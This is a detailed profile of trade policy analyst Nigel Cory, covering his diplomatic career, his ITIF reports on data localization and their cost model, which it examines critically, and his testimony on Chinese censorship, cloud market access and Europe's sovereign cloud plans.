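# Nigel Cory: career and writing on digital trade, data governance and AI

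## From Australian diplomacy to a Washington think tank

Nigel Cory is an Australian trade policy specialist who writes about government rules on data that crosses borders. He is known mainly for two reports, from 2017 and 2021, on the barriers countries put up to these data flows, and for arguing that governments should hold companies responsible for how they treat data but let them choose where to store it. He wrote both reports at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, where he worked until August 2024. He is now a director at Crowell Global Advisors, an affiliate of the law firm Crowell & Moring. His work there covers data flows, cloud computing, quantum computing and artificial intelligence, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Nigel Cory, Crowell Global Advisors* (2026).

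### Education and foreign service

Cory's parents farmed in outback Australia and "exported everything they grew", he told Rodgers (2024) in *Crowell & Moring International Hires IT Foundation Leader*, an article for the legal news service Law360. He credits the farm with making him look overseas. He was explaining his career in the week of a new job, so he may have made it sound more coherent than it was, but his early choices fit the account. He studied international business and commerce at Griffith University in Brisbane. The Globalist's *Nigel Cory*, an early author page, lists two bachelor's degrees and ITIF's *Nigel Cory* lists one, which probably means he took a double degree. He also studied Mandarin and Chinese culture at Wuhan University and Sun Yat-sen University, and interned for Samsung in South Korea. None of his biographies dates his time in China, so it is unclear whether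 he went during or after his Griffith degree.

Cory then spent eight years in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. His work included the Doha Round, the World Trade Organization talks that opened in Qatar in 2001, and economic and trade issues for the G20. He spent four of the eight years in Malaysia, where he worked on trade, economic and security questions.

He also served in Afghanistan as deputy director of a joint American and Australian provincial reconstruction team, a unit of civilians and soldiers that ran development work in one province. *Nigel Cory*, a profile on The Org, a site of company organisation charts, places the team in Uruzgan. The Australians and Americans had taken over there from a Dutch team. DeSilva-Ranasinghe (2011), introducing an interview with the diplomat who led the Australian side in its first year, describes their task as continuing the Dutch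 programmes after the Netherlands withdrew. Cory must therefore have served there after the Dutch left.

Cory's biographies put his ministry service at eight years but don't give the dates. According to The Org, he advised at the G20 leaders' summit in Cannes, which took place in November 2011, and started at ITIF in September 2015, after a research job elsewhere. If he left the ministry between those dates, he joined it between late 2003 and late 2007. This is only an estimate, because The Org is a weak source.

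No account of those years mentions data or technology. Cory already had practical experience of how governments negotiate over trade, but he seems to have begun specialising in data and technology in Washington.

### From Southeast Asia to data

Neither Cory's biographies nor Rodgers gives his reason for leaving the ministry. He took a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown University in Washington, the date of which is also not given. He may have moved to the city for the degree, but that is a guess.

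Before ITIF, Cory was a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large foreign policy think tank, where he worked for its Southeast Asia programme, the Sumitro Chair. His biographies list nothing he published there, but the chair's newsletter gives some idea of the work. In the issue of 6 August 2015, *Aquino’s Legacy Secure but Philippines’ Challenges Remain* (Nguyen and Juenemann, 2015) assessed the outgoing Philippine president's record on corruption, defence and peace in Mindanao. Juenemann had the same job title as Cory. Short news items on each country follow, and two of those on Indonesia concern trade. Jakarta had just raised import tariffs on more than 1,000 products, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, had published a study of the country's drift towards non-tariff barriers, which are rules that restrict imports without taxing them.

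By October Cory was writing about the same problem for a general audience. His article *Jokowi and the Hopes for a More Dynamic Indonesia* (2015) appeared in The Globalist on 26 October, as the Indonesian president Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, visited the United States. The Globalist introduces Cory as an analyst at ITIF, which is consistent with the September start date given by The Org and with Rodgers's remark that Cory had spent nearly a decade there when he left in August 2024.

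Much of Cory's later writing follows the pattern of this short article. He argued that Indonesia had relied too heavily on coal, palm oil and other commodities. Natural resources made up 68 per cent of its exports in 2011, prices were falling, and growth of 4.7 per cent was the lowest in six years. In his view, Indonesia needed foreign capital and technology to grow by other means, but its own rules were keeping them out. He took his list of those rules from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the US government. The list included import licences for technology products, strict equipment certification requirements, local content requirements, and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology as a condition of market entry. It also included forced localization, which meant requiring certain things to be made or kept in Indonesia,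 including medicines, mobile phones, laptops and data storage.

Cory concluded that Jokowi's reform programme and the interests of US companies were aligned. That may be true of some of the rules, but the article offers little evidence for it. USTR's job is to represent American exporters, so its list records what they object to, and Cory did not estimate what any single rule cost Indonesia. He attributed the policies to populism and vested interests and did not consider whether any of them had a better reason. His most concrete comparison was with Malaysia, where he had served. The World Bank ranked Malaysia 18th in the world for ease of doing business and Indonesia 114th, but the ranking covers the whole business climate and can't isolate the effect of trade rules.

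His title at ITIF at this stage was trade policy analyst, and remained so in 2017. An undated BRINK News contributor page, *Senior Trade Policy Analyst at Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, shows that he had been promoted to the senior post and was covering data flows, intellectual property and digital trade. He left as associate director of trade policy, the title Crowell & Moring (2024) gave when announcing his arrival. Rodgers and The Org both simplify by giving him that last title for his whole time at ITIF.

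### How a rule about data becomes a trade barrier

Most of Cory's later writing depends on the idea that data storage belongs in a list with medicines and laptops, because a rule about where data is stored can shut out a foreign supplier much as a customs duty shuts out foreign goods.

A furniture maker with 200 employees might pay a subscription for payroll software from a company abroad. Every month it uploads names, salaries, tax numbers and bank details, and the supplier's servers, in the supplier's own country, calculate each employee's pay and send back the payslips. The purchase is an example of **digital trade**, the sale or transfer of data, products or services across borders by electronic means.

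The furniture maker's government might order companies to keep payroll records on servers inside the country. This is **data localization**, a legal or practical requirement to store or process data inside the country it comes from. The supplier would have to rent or build capacity there, and perhaps run a separate copy of its system for that market, or give up the customers. For a small supplier, giving them up may be cheaper. A domestic payroll firm with servers at home avoids these costs. A government can also create a practical requirement without a legal order. If officials have to approve every transfer of records abroad, and approval takes months, most companies will store the records locally.

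For the foreign supplier, the order works as a **non-tariff barrier**, a rule or practice other than a customs duty that restricts imports or foreign suppliers. The term describes the rule's effect, not its motive. A food safety rule also keeps some imports out, but few people would call it protectionist for that reason alone. The government in the example might want to help local payroll firms, ensure that labour inspectors can reach the records, or prevent a foreign intelligence service from reading them. In practice these motives mix, which is one reason people who agree on what a localization rule does can still disagree about whether it is protectionist.

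**Data governance** is the set of rules on who may collect, use, move and access data. For the payroll records, it covers which clerks may open the salary file, how long the supplier may keep it, whether the supplier may sell what it learns from it, and when the tax office or a foreign police force may demand a copy. Localization is one possible rule within data governance, but Cory tends to contrast the two. ITIF's list of his presentations includes a June 2022 talk at a forum in Beijing titled "Data Localization vs. Data Governance". The reasoning behind the contrast is that most of what people want from data rules, such as security, confidentiality and limits on resale, depends on what the supplier does rather than where its servers are.

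A reasonable reply is that a rule is only as useful as a government's power to enforce it, and a supplier with no office, staff or property in the country can ignore a fine. Local servers give the authorities something to seize. The strength of this argument depends on the supplier. A large cloud company with many local customers has plenty to lose by defying a regulator, wherever its servers are, while a small foreign firm may have very little. Agreements between governments to help each other's investigators would partly solve the problem where they exist and work quickly.

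### ITIF's outlook and funding

Cory developed these arguments at ITIF, a nonprofit that Robert D. Atkinson founded in 2006 and leads as president. ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan and open to evidence against its positions, but it starts from the firm view that innovation is almost always a force for good and that public policy should almost always lean towards encouraging it. It wants businesses, including large corporations, to compete under relatively few restrictions. It is not libertarian, however, since it also supports public spending on research and skills, and one of its centres promotes an industrial strategy to keep the United States ahead in advanced industries.

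ITIF supports open trade, but holds that trade and foreign investment speed up innovation only where companies make their decisions voluntarily and in competition. It objects to governments that limit imports, discriminate against foreign firms, weaken intellectual property or demand technology in return for market access. It calls this "innovation mercantilism", which roughly means pursuing a national technology industry at other countries' expense. It sees action against these practices as support for free trade rather than protectionism.

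ITIF had recommended penalties like the first Trump administration's decision to end duty-free access for India and Turkey under the Generalized System of Preferences, and it counts that decision as evidence of its influence. The programme lets developing countries sell many goods to the United States without paying tariffs. Threatening to withdraw this access makes trade freer if it persuades a government to drop its restrictions, but if the government holds out, both sides end up with barriers, and it is hard to see how that helps free trade.

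ITIF also holds a principle that bears directly on data: policies that put the self-interest of individuals, including consumers, above the broader public interest are almost always harmful. European data protection law instead treats control over personal data as a right of the person concerned. Someone who starts from ITIF's principle will ask how much innovation a privacy rule would prevent. Better estimates of that loss will not settle a disagreement with someone who starts from the European view, because that person may accept the loss without much argument.

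Companies and trade associations make up 55 of the 61 entries in ITIF's *Our Supporters*, which lists everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Five of the others are foundations and one is anonymous. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services around the world, as well as Apple, Meta, Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic. Localization rules raise costs for several of these companies, so they stand to gain when a government takes Cory's advice. Donors with an interest in intellectual property, the other strand of his work, include the Motion Picture Association, Disney and Universal Music. In May 2024 Cory urged the US Congress to look again at blocking piracy websites, a measure that film and music companies have long wanted.

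The list covers a year after Cory left and gives no amounts above the threshold, so it cannot show who paid for what while he was there. One grant from his time is on record. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* lists $100,000 for general support over two years from November 2020. ITIF says it keeps its editorial independence and has an internal code of ethics. A think tank with ITIF's principles would probably oppose data localization whoever funded it, and companies that dislike localization would have good reason to fund it, so the agreement between ITIF and its donors is weak evidence that money changed any conclusion. Still, the agreement gives readers a good reason to check the numbers in Cory's reports.

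## The reports on barriers to data flows, 2017 to 2021

Less than two years after he joined ITIF, Cory (2017) argued in *Cross-Border Data Flows* that governments gain little from forcing companies to keep data in the country and harm their own economies by doing so. Governments usually defend these rules as a way to protect privacy and security or to attract jobs, but Cory thought both defenses were mistaken.

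Cory's privacy argument depends on legal nexus, a connection with a country strong enough to bring a company under its laws. A foreign bank with local branches must obey local privacy law wherever it keeps its customers' records, so it can't escape the law by moving them abroad. Cory accepted that this doesn't hold for a company with no premises, business or marketing in the country, such as a small foreign firm whose website a few residents visit. He wrote that most firms in digital trade have legal nexus, but gave no figures. The exception matters because he also thought that data barriers were hardest on small firms that operate only online, and these are the most likely to lack legal nexus.

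He wrote more bluntly that "the location of these systems has no effect on security." A server in Colombia is as safe as one in Brazil if the operator runs it equally well. Some cloud companies let customers hold the encryption keys, so that not even the provider can read the data. Large providers can also afford specialists that a small business can't, so a rule that pushes the business off a foreign cloud and onto its own machines could leave it less safe.

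Data centres employ few people and need expensive equipment, which countries usually import. Cory's main example was a $1 billion centre that Apple built in North Carolina. It created 50 full-time jobs, plus another 250 in the area in work such as security and maintenance.

The cost figures in the 2017 report came from other people's studies. The US International Trade Commission had estimated that removing foreign digital trade barriers would raise American GDP by 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Other researchers put the loss from data barriers at 0.7 to 1.7 per cent of GDP in seven economies, including Brazil, China, India and the European Union. Several of the report's figures measure something other than the cost of existing localization rules. The Commission's estimate covers many kinds of digital trade barrier, and the best-known figure for Brazil, a 54 per cent rise in the price of some cloud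 services, is for a plan that Brazil never carried out.

### A gap in the evidence

Cory himself thought the evidence was limited. In *Surveying the Damage*, Cory (2020) wrote that surveys of data flows and of the restrictions on them were "few and far between", and that this hampered both policy debates and trade negotiations. Most estimates came from economic models, which need inputs that only firms know, such as how much data each kind of firm uses. He wanted governments, trade associations and international bodies to ask firms for this information.

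The largest survey Cory found came from Japan, where about 4,000 medium and large firms replied. Five per cent said that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected their transfers of data abroad, and 8 per cent said the same of China's cybersecurity law. Cory called the result relatively large because the affected firms were probably the most international and innovative, and about a fifth of respondents knew nothing about the laws. He may be right, but most of the firms reported no effect. He also wrote that 30 per cent of "firms surveyed" had moved their data storage into the EU because of GDPR. The researchers seem to have asked about this only at firms that had already reported an effect, so the number that moved their storage would be about 60 rather than 1,200.

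The other surveys were small, and Cory reported their sizes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, collected 259 responses in one and 77 in another. In a survey of almost 300 Latin American companies, 45 per cent rated data localization at least a medium obstacle, though Cory noted that it ranked behind problems such as poor logistics and customs.

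### Counting the barriers

Eighteen months later, Cory tried to fill part of the gap with *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (Cory and Dascoli, 2021), which updated the 2017 list and added an economic model. His co-author, Luke Dascoli, was a research assistant at ITIF. The acknowledgements disclose that the IT Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, paid for part of the work.

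Cory and Dascoli counted 144 localization measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017, and another 38 under consideration. China had the most, with 29, followed by India with 12, Russia with 9 and Turkey with 7. Some cover a specific type of data, such as health records, maps, tax files or payments. Others cover loosely defined categories like "important" or "sensitive" data, which can include a lot of ordinary business information. Cory and Dascoli also counted de facto localization, where transfers are legal but too slow, costly or risky to be practical.

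They thought all these rules were bad, but some were worse than others. The mildest require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country but let it send another abroad. Stricter rules require local storage but may let companies process the data elsewhere. De facto localization is stricter still, followed by outright bans on transfers. In the strictest cases, governments use licences and certificates to keep foreign firms from handling the data at all.

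The total depends heavily on the de facto category. For example, Cory and Dascoli count a Mexican privacy law as localization because it requires consent for many transfers abroad. In their OECD paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) counted only explicit requirements to store or process data in the country. They chose this narrower definition to avoid "subjective discussions" about which other rules might have the same result, and they named Cory and Dascoli as using the broader one. They found close to 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023, about a third fewer than Cory and Dascoli had found two years earlier.

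Growth is harder to measure than the total. The Mexican law dates from 2010, and the 2021 list also has a Quebec rule from 2006 and a Los Angeles requirement from 2009 that Google keep the city's data in the United States. Unless the 2017 count already included all such rules, part of the apparent doubling comes from more thorough searching. Still, there is little doubt that the number rose. More than half of the measures that Del Giovane and colleagues counted had appeared since 2015, and over two thirds of the total combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025), in *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, found 124 measures for non-personal data alone, although some promote sharing.

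In January 2026, Cory repeated the totals from the 2021 count, by then more than four years old, in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership* (Cory, 2026). He described them as his review of "available data at the time".

### The motives behind the rules

Cory and Dascoli argued that governments have mixed motives for nearly every localization proposal, and that officials often cite privacy or security in public while pursuing something else. In their account, some policymakers sincerely but wrongly believe that data is safer when stored domestically. Others want to favour local companies, and increasingly describe this as "data sovereignty". Authoritarian governments want to censor and watch their citizens. Police forces and financial regulators want quick access to records. A few governments fear that sanctions could cut them off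 from foreign payment networks, as in 2014, when sanctions forced Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Crimea.

The evidence for these motives is strong for Vietnam and weaker for Europe. Vietnam requires online companies to keep at least one server in the country for inspection and to remove illegal content within three hours of notice, and the ministry that runs its police also handles data protection. For Europe, Cory and Dascoli quoted Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron calling for digital sovereignty and treated this as plain protectionism. But a government may want to help its own cloud companies and also worry about depending on a few foreign suppliers for essential services, and a leader can express both concerns in the same speech. Del Giovane and colleagues agreed that a government's stated aim can hide another one, but cautioned that outsiders often struggle to identify the real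 aim.

### How the cost model works

Cory and Dascoli wanted to know how tighter government restrictions on data affect an economy. No long historical record of data restrictions existed, so they built a substitute from the OECD's indicators of product market regulation, which measure how far a country's rules restrict competition. Their data restrictiveness index averages selected indicators to score each country from 0 (most open) to 6 (most restrictive). They calculated it for 46 countries at five-year intervals.

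A restriction on data should harm a telecoms company more than a quarry. To account for this, each industry's reliance on data, or data intensity, is measured as the logarithm of its software spending per worker, using American figures for 2013. Multiplying a country's index by an industry's data intensity gives a combined score for that industry in that country.

They then ran three regressions, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. The equation was the same each time:

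ln(outcome) = constant + θ × (combined score one year earlier) + country-year effects + industry-year effects + error

The outcomes were the volume of an industry's output, its productivity and its prices. The one-year lag gives a policy time to work and makes it less likely that the outcome caused the policy. The country-year and industry-year effects remove the effect of anything that hit a whole country or a whole industry in a given year, such as a recession. The number of interest, θ, was −0.073 for output, −0.029 for productivity and 0.014 for prices.

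Cory and Dascoli read these as showing that a one-point rise in a country's index cuts output by 7 per cent, lowers productivity by 2.9 per cent and raises prices by 1.5 per cent over five years. To get figures for a particular country, they multiplied these effects by the change in its index. China's index rose by 0.25, from 3.88 in 2013 to 4.13 in 2018, which multiplied by 7 per cent gives a loss of about 1.7 per cent of output. They made the same calculation for three other countries.

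| Country | Index, 2013 | Index, 2018 | Output | Productivity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.88 | 4.13 | −1.7% | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Indonesia | 2.03 | 3.14 | −7.8% | −3.2% | +1.6% |
| Russia | 1.38 | 2.08 | −4.9% | −2.0% | +1.0% |
| South Africa | 2.17 | 3.47 | −9.1% | −3.7% | +1.9% |

### Weaknesses in the model

The main weakness is the index. For the years before 2018, Cory and Dascoli built it from two indicators, administrative barriers to startups and the opacity of administration and regulation. A country's score therefore rises when it makes companies harder to register, even if it doesn't restrict data. Software-heavy industries may also depend more than most on new companies. If so, barriers to startups would hold these industries back even in a country with no data restrictions, and the damage would appear in the regression as an effect of restricting data.

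The China figures suggest that the index doesn't follow localization closely. China had more localization measures than any other country on Cory and Dascoli's list, and it adopted its cybersecurity law between the index's two readings. Yet its index rose the least of the four countries, and its estimated loss of output is less than a fifth of South Africa's.

The OECD also reorganised its indicators in 2018, so Cory and Dascoli built that year's index from five different ones, including barriers in service and network sectors. Every loss in the table is therefore calculated by subtracting a 2013 score from a 2018 score that measures something else. They defended the switch by showing that the two years' scores had a correlation of about 0.5, not far below the 0.6 between 2008 and 2013. But a correlation of 0.5 is low enough that the new indicators could explain large changes in rank, such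 as Russia's move from 39th to 12th.

Moving from the equation to the headline figures raises another problem, because the coefficient applies to the combined score, not to the index alone. A one-point rise in the index reduces output by 7 per cent only in an industry with a data intensity of 1, and the scale on the chart of data intensities goes up to 10. At an intensity of 5, the same coefficient implies a fall of about 30 per cent, unless the scores were rescaled in a step the paper doesn't describe. The country-year effects also remove any effect the index has on all of a country's industries alike, which leaves a comparison between data-heavy and other industries in the same country. That comparison can show which industries suffer more, but it can't give the loss to the whole economy.

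The regressions cover 28 developed countries, none of which is among the four in the table. Cory and Dascoli argued that the results are still useful for other countries because they are statistically significant and the model has extensive controls. But significance in a sample of rich countries does little to show whether the same relationships hold in Indonesia. They also chose the four countries partly because the changes in their index agreed with the list of localization measures, so that agreement doesn't test the index. Even within the sample, the price result is weaker than the other two, with a p-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

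Cory and Dascoli acknowledged several of these limits. They called the estimates indicative, described the index as a proxy, and warned that it could overstate or understate the restrictions in some countries. They preferred it to the OECD's more relevant index of digital services restrictions because the OECD index began only in 2014 and varied little between countries. This is a reasonable explanation for using a poor measure, but it doesn't make the resulting percentages reliable.

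### Other estimates of the cost

Ferracane, van der Marel and Kren also found that data restrictions do economic harm, using a more direct measure, an index of actual data policies in 64 countries from 2006 to 2017. *The Cost of Data Protectionism*, their article for a Brussels think tank, predicted that lifting restrictions on cross-border flows would raise imports of services by 5 per cent on average, and that lifting data restrictions generally would raise productivity by about 4.5 per cent. Rules on the domestic use of data, such as having to appoint a data protection officer, reduced productivity slightly more than rules on transfers. Some of the lost productivity therefore comes from ordinary privacy regulation, which a ban on localization would leave in place.

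*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, estimates much smaller costs. In its simulations, removing all existing localization measures would raise global GDP by 0.18 per cent, though low-income countries would gain over 1 per cent. If every country required local storage but still allowed transfers, the effect would be close to zero, which the summary gives as a small loss and the main text as a small gain. The damage comes from banning transfers, which would cost about half a per cent of global GDP if the bans covered only finance, telecoms and computer services, and about 4.6 per cent if every country banned all transfers.

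These figures aren't directly comparable with Cory and Dascoli's. Output includes goods that companies sell to each other, so it can fall further than GDP, and the 0.18 per cent estimate assumes that de facto restrictions stay in place. Even so, it is hard to believe that five years of tighter rules cost South Africa 3.7 per cent of its productivity when a worldwide ban on data transfers would cost 4.6 per cent of GDP.

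The OECD and WTO simulation also includes a benefit that Cory and Dascoli's model leaves out, which is that people buy more from foreign companies they trust with their data. In the simulation, abolishing all rules on data flows would lower global GDP by 0.9 per cent, while letting data move under safeguards everywhere would raise it by nearly 1.8 per cent. Cory does not oppose safeguards as such, since he and Dascoli wanted companies that send data abroad to be held responsible for any misuse. But the beneficial safeguards in the simulation include transfers that a public authority has approved in advance. This is the European approach, and Cory and Dascoli thought GDPR could become the world's largest case of de facto localization.

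The newer numbers also rest on weak evidence. The estimates of trust and storage costs draw on a questionnaire that 85 businesses completed, and about a third of them didn't know what the effects would be. The OECD and WTO authors warn that accurate data on the restrictiveness of these rules doesn't exist, and advise readers to pay more attention to how the costs arise than to any single figure. Some of these researchers also know one another. Cory and Dascoli thanked both van der Marel and Javier López González, who co-wrote the OECD studies, for their advice.

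### Whether localization protects anyone

Safety benefits could justify the cost of localization, but Cory argues that it doesn't make people safer. His case is strongest on cybersecurity. Security teams spot attacks by comparing information from many countries, and localization can stop them from sharing it. Payment and cloud companies told Del Giovane and colleagues much the same. In his 2026 testimony, Cory also cited the legal scholars Peter Swire and DebBrae Kennedy-Mayo, who found that localization harms 13 of the 14 controls in a leading international security standard. About 70 per cent of respondents to the business questionnaire doubted that local storage improves security, privacy or innovation, or were unsure. This result deserves less weight because businesses bear the costs of localization, which gives them a reason to doubt its benefits.

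His case is weaker where the threat is a government. He and Dascoli warned that China and Russia want physical access to data centres because it helps them watch their citizens. If so, location does affect who can read the data, and a country has some reason to keep sensitive records away from a foreign state it distrusts. Encryption reduces the risk when only the customer holds the keys, but many services, such as payroll, have to read the data. Cory's other answer was a "Geneva Convention for Data", an agreement among democracies on when governments may demand access. He proposed it in 2017 and was still calling for it in 2021.

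He and Dascoli wanted rules that give police and regulators access to data instead of rules on where it is stored. Local storage often doesn't give investigators what they need. The other half of an email exchange may be held by a provider abroad, and even when a server is in the country, a regulator may need the company to decrypt the data on it. They recommended faster legal assistance between governments and agreements that let investigators request data directly from foreign companies. Some countries already regulate access instead of location. New Zealand, for example, lets businesses keep their records overseas if they meet conditions on integrity and access. Del Giovane and colleagues suggested that other governments consider access conditions for non-personal data.

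## Testimony and commentary on digital trade at ITIF, 2020 to 2024

On 30 June 2020 Cory told a US Senate trade subcommittee that censorship can shut out foreign suppliers much as a localization rule does, and that China uses it this way. The Senate Finance Committee published his testimony in the hearing record, *Censorship as a Non-Tariff Barrier to Trade* (2021).

### Censorship as a trade barrier

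The most visible barrier is the Great Firewall, a filtering system that blocks Chinese users from more than 10,000 websites. Cory also drew the senators' attention to less visible barriers. China slows foreign sites until they are barely usable, withholds licences from foreign internet firms, limits the number of foreign films in its cinemas and makes multinationals buy their private connections from state telecoms companies. He accepted that the main motive was political, but Chinese firms still got a protected home market to grow in before competing abroad.

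His best evidence of discrimination was that Chinese censors tend to block foreign sites entirely but may ask domestic ones to remove individual pages. This matters because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect public morals or public order only if the restriction is necessary and isn't disguised protectionism. A government that can filter single pages will find it hard to show that it needs to block an entire search engine. Nobody had tested the argument in a WTO dispute. Clete Willems, a former Trump White House official who also testified, thought the United States had a strong case but preferred to negotiate explicit rules on censorship.

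Cory said that American firms had lost hundreds of billions of dollars over 20 years. He showed no calculation for that total, but he did show how he estimated losses in search and cloud services. For search, he assumed that Google would have kept the 37 per cent of the Chinese market it held in 2010, the year it closed its search engine there, and put its losses between 2013 and 2019 at $32.5 billion. If Google had overtaken its local rival, as it did in South Korea, the estimate would be $61.3 billion.

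To estimate losses in cloud services, Cory assumed that Amazon and Microsoft would have held the same share of the Chinese market as they did across the Asia-Pacific region. This gave a loss of $656 million for 2017 and 2018, or $1.6 billion with China left out of the regional average. He called his headline figures conservative, but he used the lower estimate for Google and the higher one for cloud. The higher one is defensible, since China makes up half the region's spending and its restrictions lower the average. But it isn't conservative to assume that the two companies would do as well against Alibaba in its home market as they do elsewhere in the region.

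### Whether American firms should stay in China

Cory asked Congress to have the US International Trade Commission study censorship, and wanted USTR to write new trade rules against it. He also asked politicians to stop telling American companies that doing business in China was immoral. *Testimony to the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Trade*, ITIF's overview of his evidence, summarizes this position as "national interest, not national moralizing". He argued that China's internet would stay censored with or without Google, and that if Google stayed away, its Chinese rival Baidu would earn the money and use it to compete with American firms elsewhere.

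But Cory thought companies should apply Chinese censorship law only inside China. Zoom, the American video-call company, had just applied it more widely, ending online meetings that commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and closing the accounts of activists in the United States and Hong Kong at Beijing's request. It later restored the accounts. Cory called Zoom's response "reactive and incomplete" but approved of its plan to remove participants by country in future. Under that plan, an American host's meeting could continue, but Zoom itself would cut off the participants in China. Cory thought governments, rather than companies, should oppose this kind of censorship.

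Beth Baltzan, a trade lawyer then at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, disagreed with the whole approach. She told the senators that real access to China's market was "illusory", because the Communist Party would grant exactly as much as it wanted, and that asking for more only gave it leverage. In 2019 China had cancelled broadcasts of American basketball games after one team's general manager tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. It had that leverage because the league wanted Chinese viewers. Baltzan proposed moving supply chains out of China, adding labour and competition rules to the WTO and keeping tariffs available.

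Cory and Baltzan were describing two effects of the same revenue from China, which can pay for research in California but also gives Beijing something to threaten. Cory quantified the first effect but did not weigh it against the second, although he agreed that China was punishing firms for speech abroad.

The senators agreed with Cory about the problem more than they shared his enthusiasm for the Chinese market. John Cornyn, the Republican chairman, pointed out that WTO rules have exceptions for public morals and national security but none for content that a government finds politically unacceptable. Bob Casey, the senior Democrat, wanted companies to disclose China's demands to the US government. Bill Cassidy, a Republican, called Baltzan's link between economic power and censorship valid. Robert Menendez, a Democrat, worried that film studios were giving up their independence "step by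 step and dollar by dollar".

Catherine Cortez Masto, another Democrat, asked Cory what would happen once Congress had its study. He replied that it would show that Washington no longer saw censorship as a minor irritant, establish what China was asking of companies, and prepare a joint response with allies. A year later, the Trade Commission was studying foreign censorship in two investigations requested by the Senate Finance Committee. Cory's *Pre-hearing Statement Regarding Investigation No. 332-585* (2021) was a submission to both. Other people had also wanted the investigations, so his testimony was probably not the only reason for them.

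### China's cloud market

In written testimony for a US-China Commission hearing on 15 April 2021, Cory (2021) explained how China keeps foreign cloud companies out without banning them. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to open its market for "computer and related services". In 2015 it classified cloud computing as a telecoms service instead, which left it much freer to restrict foreign companies. A foreign company then had to form a joint venture in which it owned less than half before it could apply for a licence. Rules issued in 2016 limited its role to "technical assistance" and barred it from signing contracts with customers. In practice, an American provider licensed its technology to a Chinese partner and taught the partner how to run it.

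Alibaba, meanwhile, could open data centres in Virginia and Silicon Valley without any such conditions. Cory again put Amazon's and Microsoft's losses at $1.6 billion, this time attributing them to China's cloud restrictions. This attribution is more accurate, because the figure measures exclusion from the market and can't separate the effects of censorship from those of licensing.

He wanted American negotiators to demand cloud access in every forum that included China, and to reject any WTO agreement on electronic commerce that lacked it or failed to ban data localization. If China still refused, the United States should restrict Chinese cloud companies and encourage its allies to do the same. His position was now somewhat closer to Baltzan's. He conceded that trade talks wouldn't make China change any policy it wasn't already prepared to change. He put his hopes in the Chinese officials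 and companies who wanted a more open digital economy, but admitted that their opponents in the security ministries seemed to have more influence.

Cory also warned against security orders that would punish American cloud providers for the actions of hackers in China. He was still making this argument three years later, in an April 2024 submission to the Commerce Department listed in ITIF's *Publications*. He wrote that a proposed rule on foreign misuse of American cloud services had "fundamental flaws" and would put the industry at a disadvantage.

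### Europe's sovereign cloud

In March 2023 Cory turned to the EU, whose cybersecurity agency was drafting a common security certificate for cloud services. Some drafts would have reserved the highest grade for providers with headquarters in the EU and protection from foreign law. A policy that favours or requires providers free from foreign ownership or foreign law is known as a **sovereign cloud** policy. France already had a national version that capped non-European shareholdings. Under such rules, neither Amazon nor Microsoft could qualify on its own, even if its servers were secure.

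Cory objected that a provider's nationality is a poor guide to how well it protects data. He developed this into a set of legal and technical tests in a 2024 paper on cloud trustworthiness. He is probably right about protection against ordinary hackers. But the European drafts also addressed a legal risk. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order an American provider to hand over data that it stores abroad. A ministry with secret files therefore has a reason to care who owns its supplier, unless the ministry alone holds the encryption keys. That reason is much weaker for a city's library records, and it doesn't justify excluding foreign companies from ordinary commercial work.

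In 2021 Cory proposed restricting Chinese cloud companies because of where they came from, with no test of their security, which makes it harder for him to attack the European position. He could answer that his proposal was retaliation, which China could end by opening its market, while Europe's plan would hit companies from a country that lets European providers in. That difference is real, but it concerns trade fairness rather than security. Willems had warned the senators in 2020 that the United States would lose moral ground if it copied the barriers it condemned. By spring 2024 the EU draft no longer included the ownership and headquarters conditions, though member states could still set their own.

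### Blocking piracy websites

While campaigning against the Great Firewall, Cory also urged governments to block websites that distribute pirated films, music and software. Piracy sites often operate from countries with weak copyright enforcement, where foreign court orders have no effect. Copyright owners can instead ask a court at home to make internet providers block their customers' access. By 2018, at least 42 countries had such measures or a legal duty to adopt them, according to a film industry count that Cory (2021) cited in *Post-Hearing Written Submission*, his August evidence to the Trade Commission.

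He denied that this was censorship. To tell the two apart, he suggested that investigators ask whether a government's stated aim matches what it does, whether it consulted openly before making the rule, whether the rule precisely defines what is illegal and lets people challenge a decision, and whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. A court order against a site dedicated to piracy can pass these tests, but an unexplained block on a foreign newspaper fails nearly all of them.

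The tests work well for the cases Cory had in mind, but less well for a repressive law that is clear and public. Thailand, for example, makes it a crime to insult the monarchy. Cory treated this as a matter of local values, and thought such restrictions were less of a trade problem if a government applied them predictably. Elsewhere in the submission he wrote that blocking a service for its political content is censorship. These positions are consistent if whether a restriction is censorship and whether it is a trade barrier are separate questions, but he often used one as evidence of the other.

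According to Cory, critics say that democracies which block websites give authoritarian governments an excuse to do the same. He replied that the United States prohibits people from posting illegal goods or publishing libels even though dictators might use the precedent. This is a good answer to the claim about precedent, since China built its firewall without waiting for democracies to set one.

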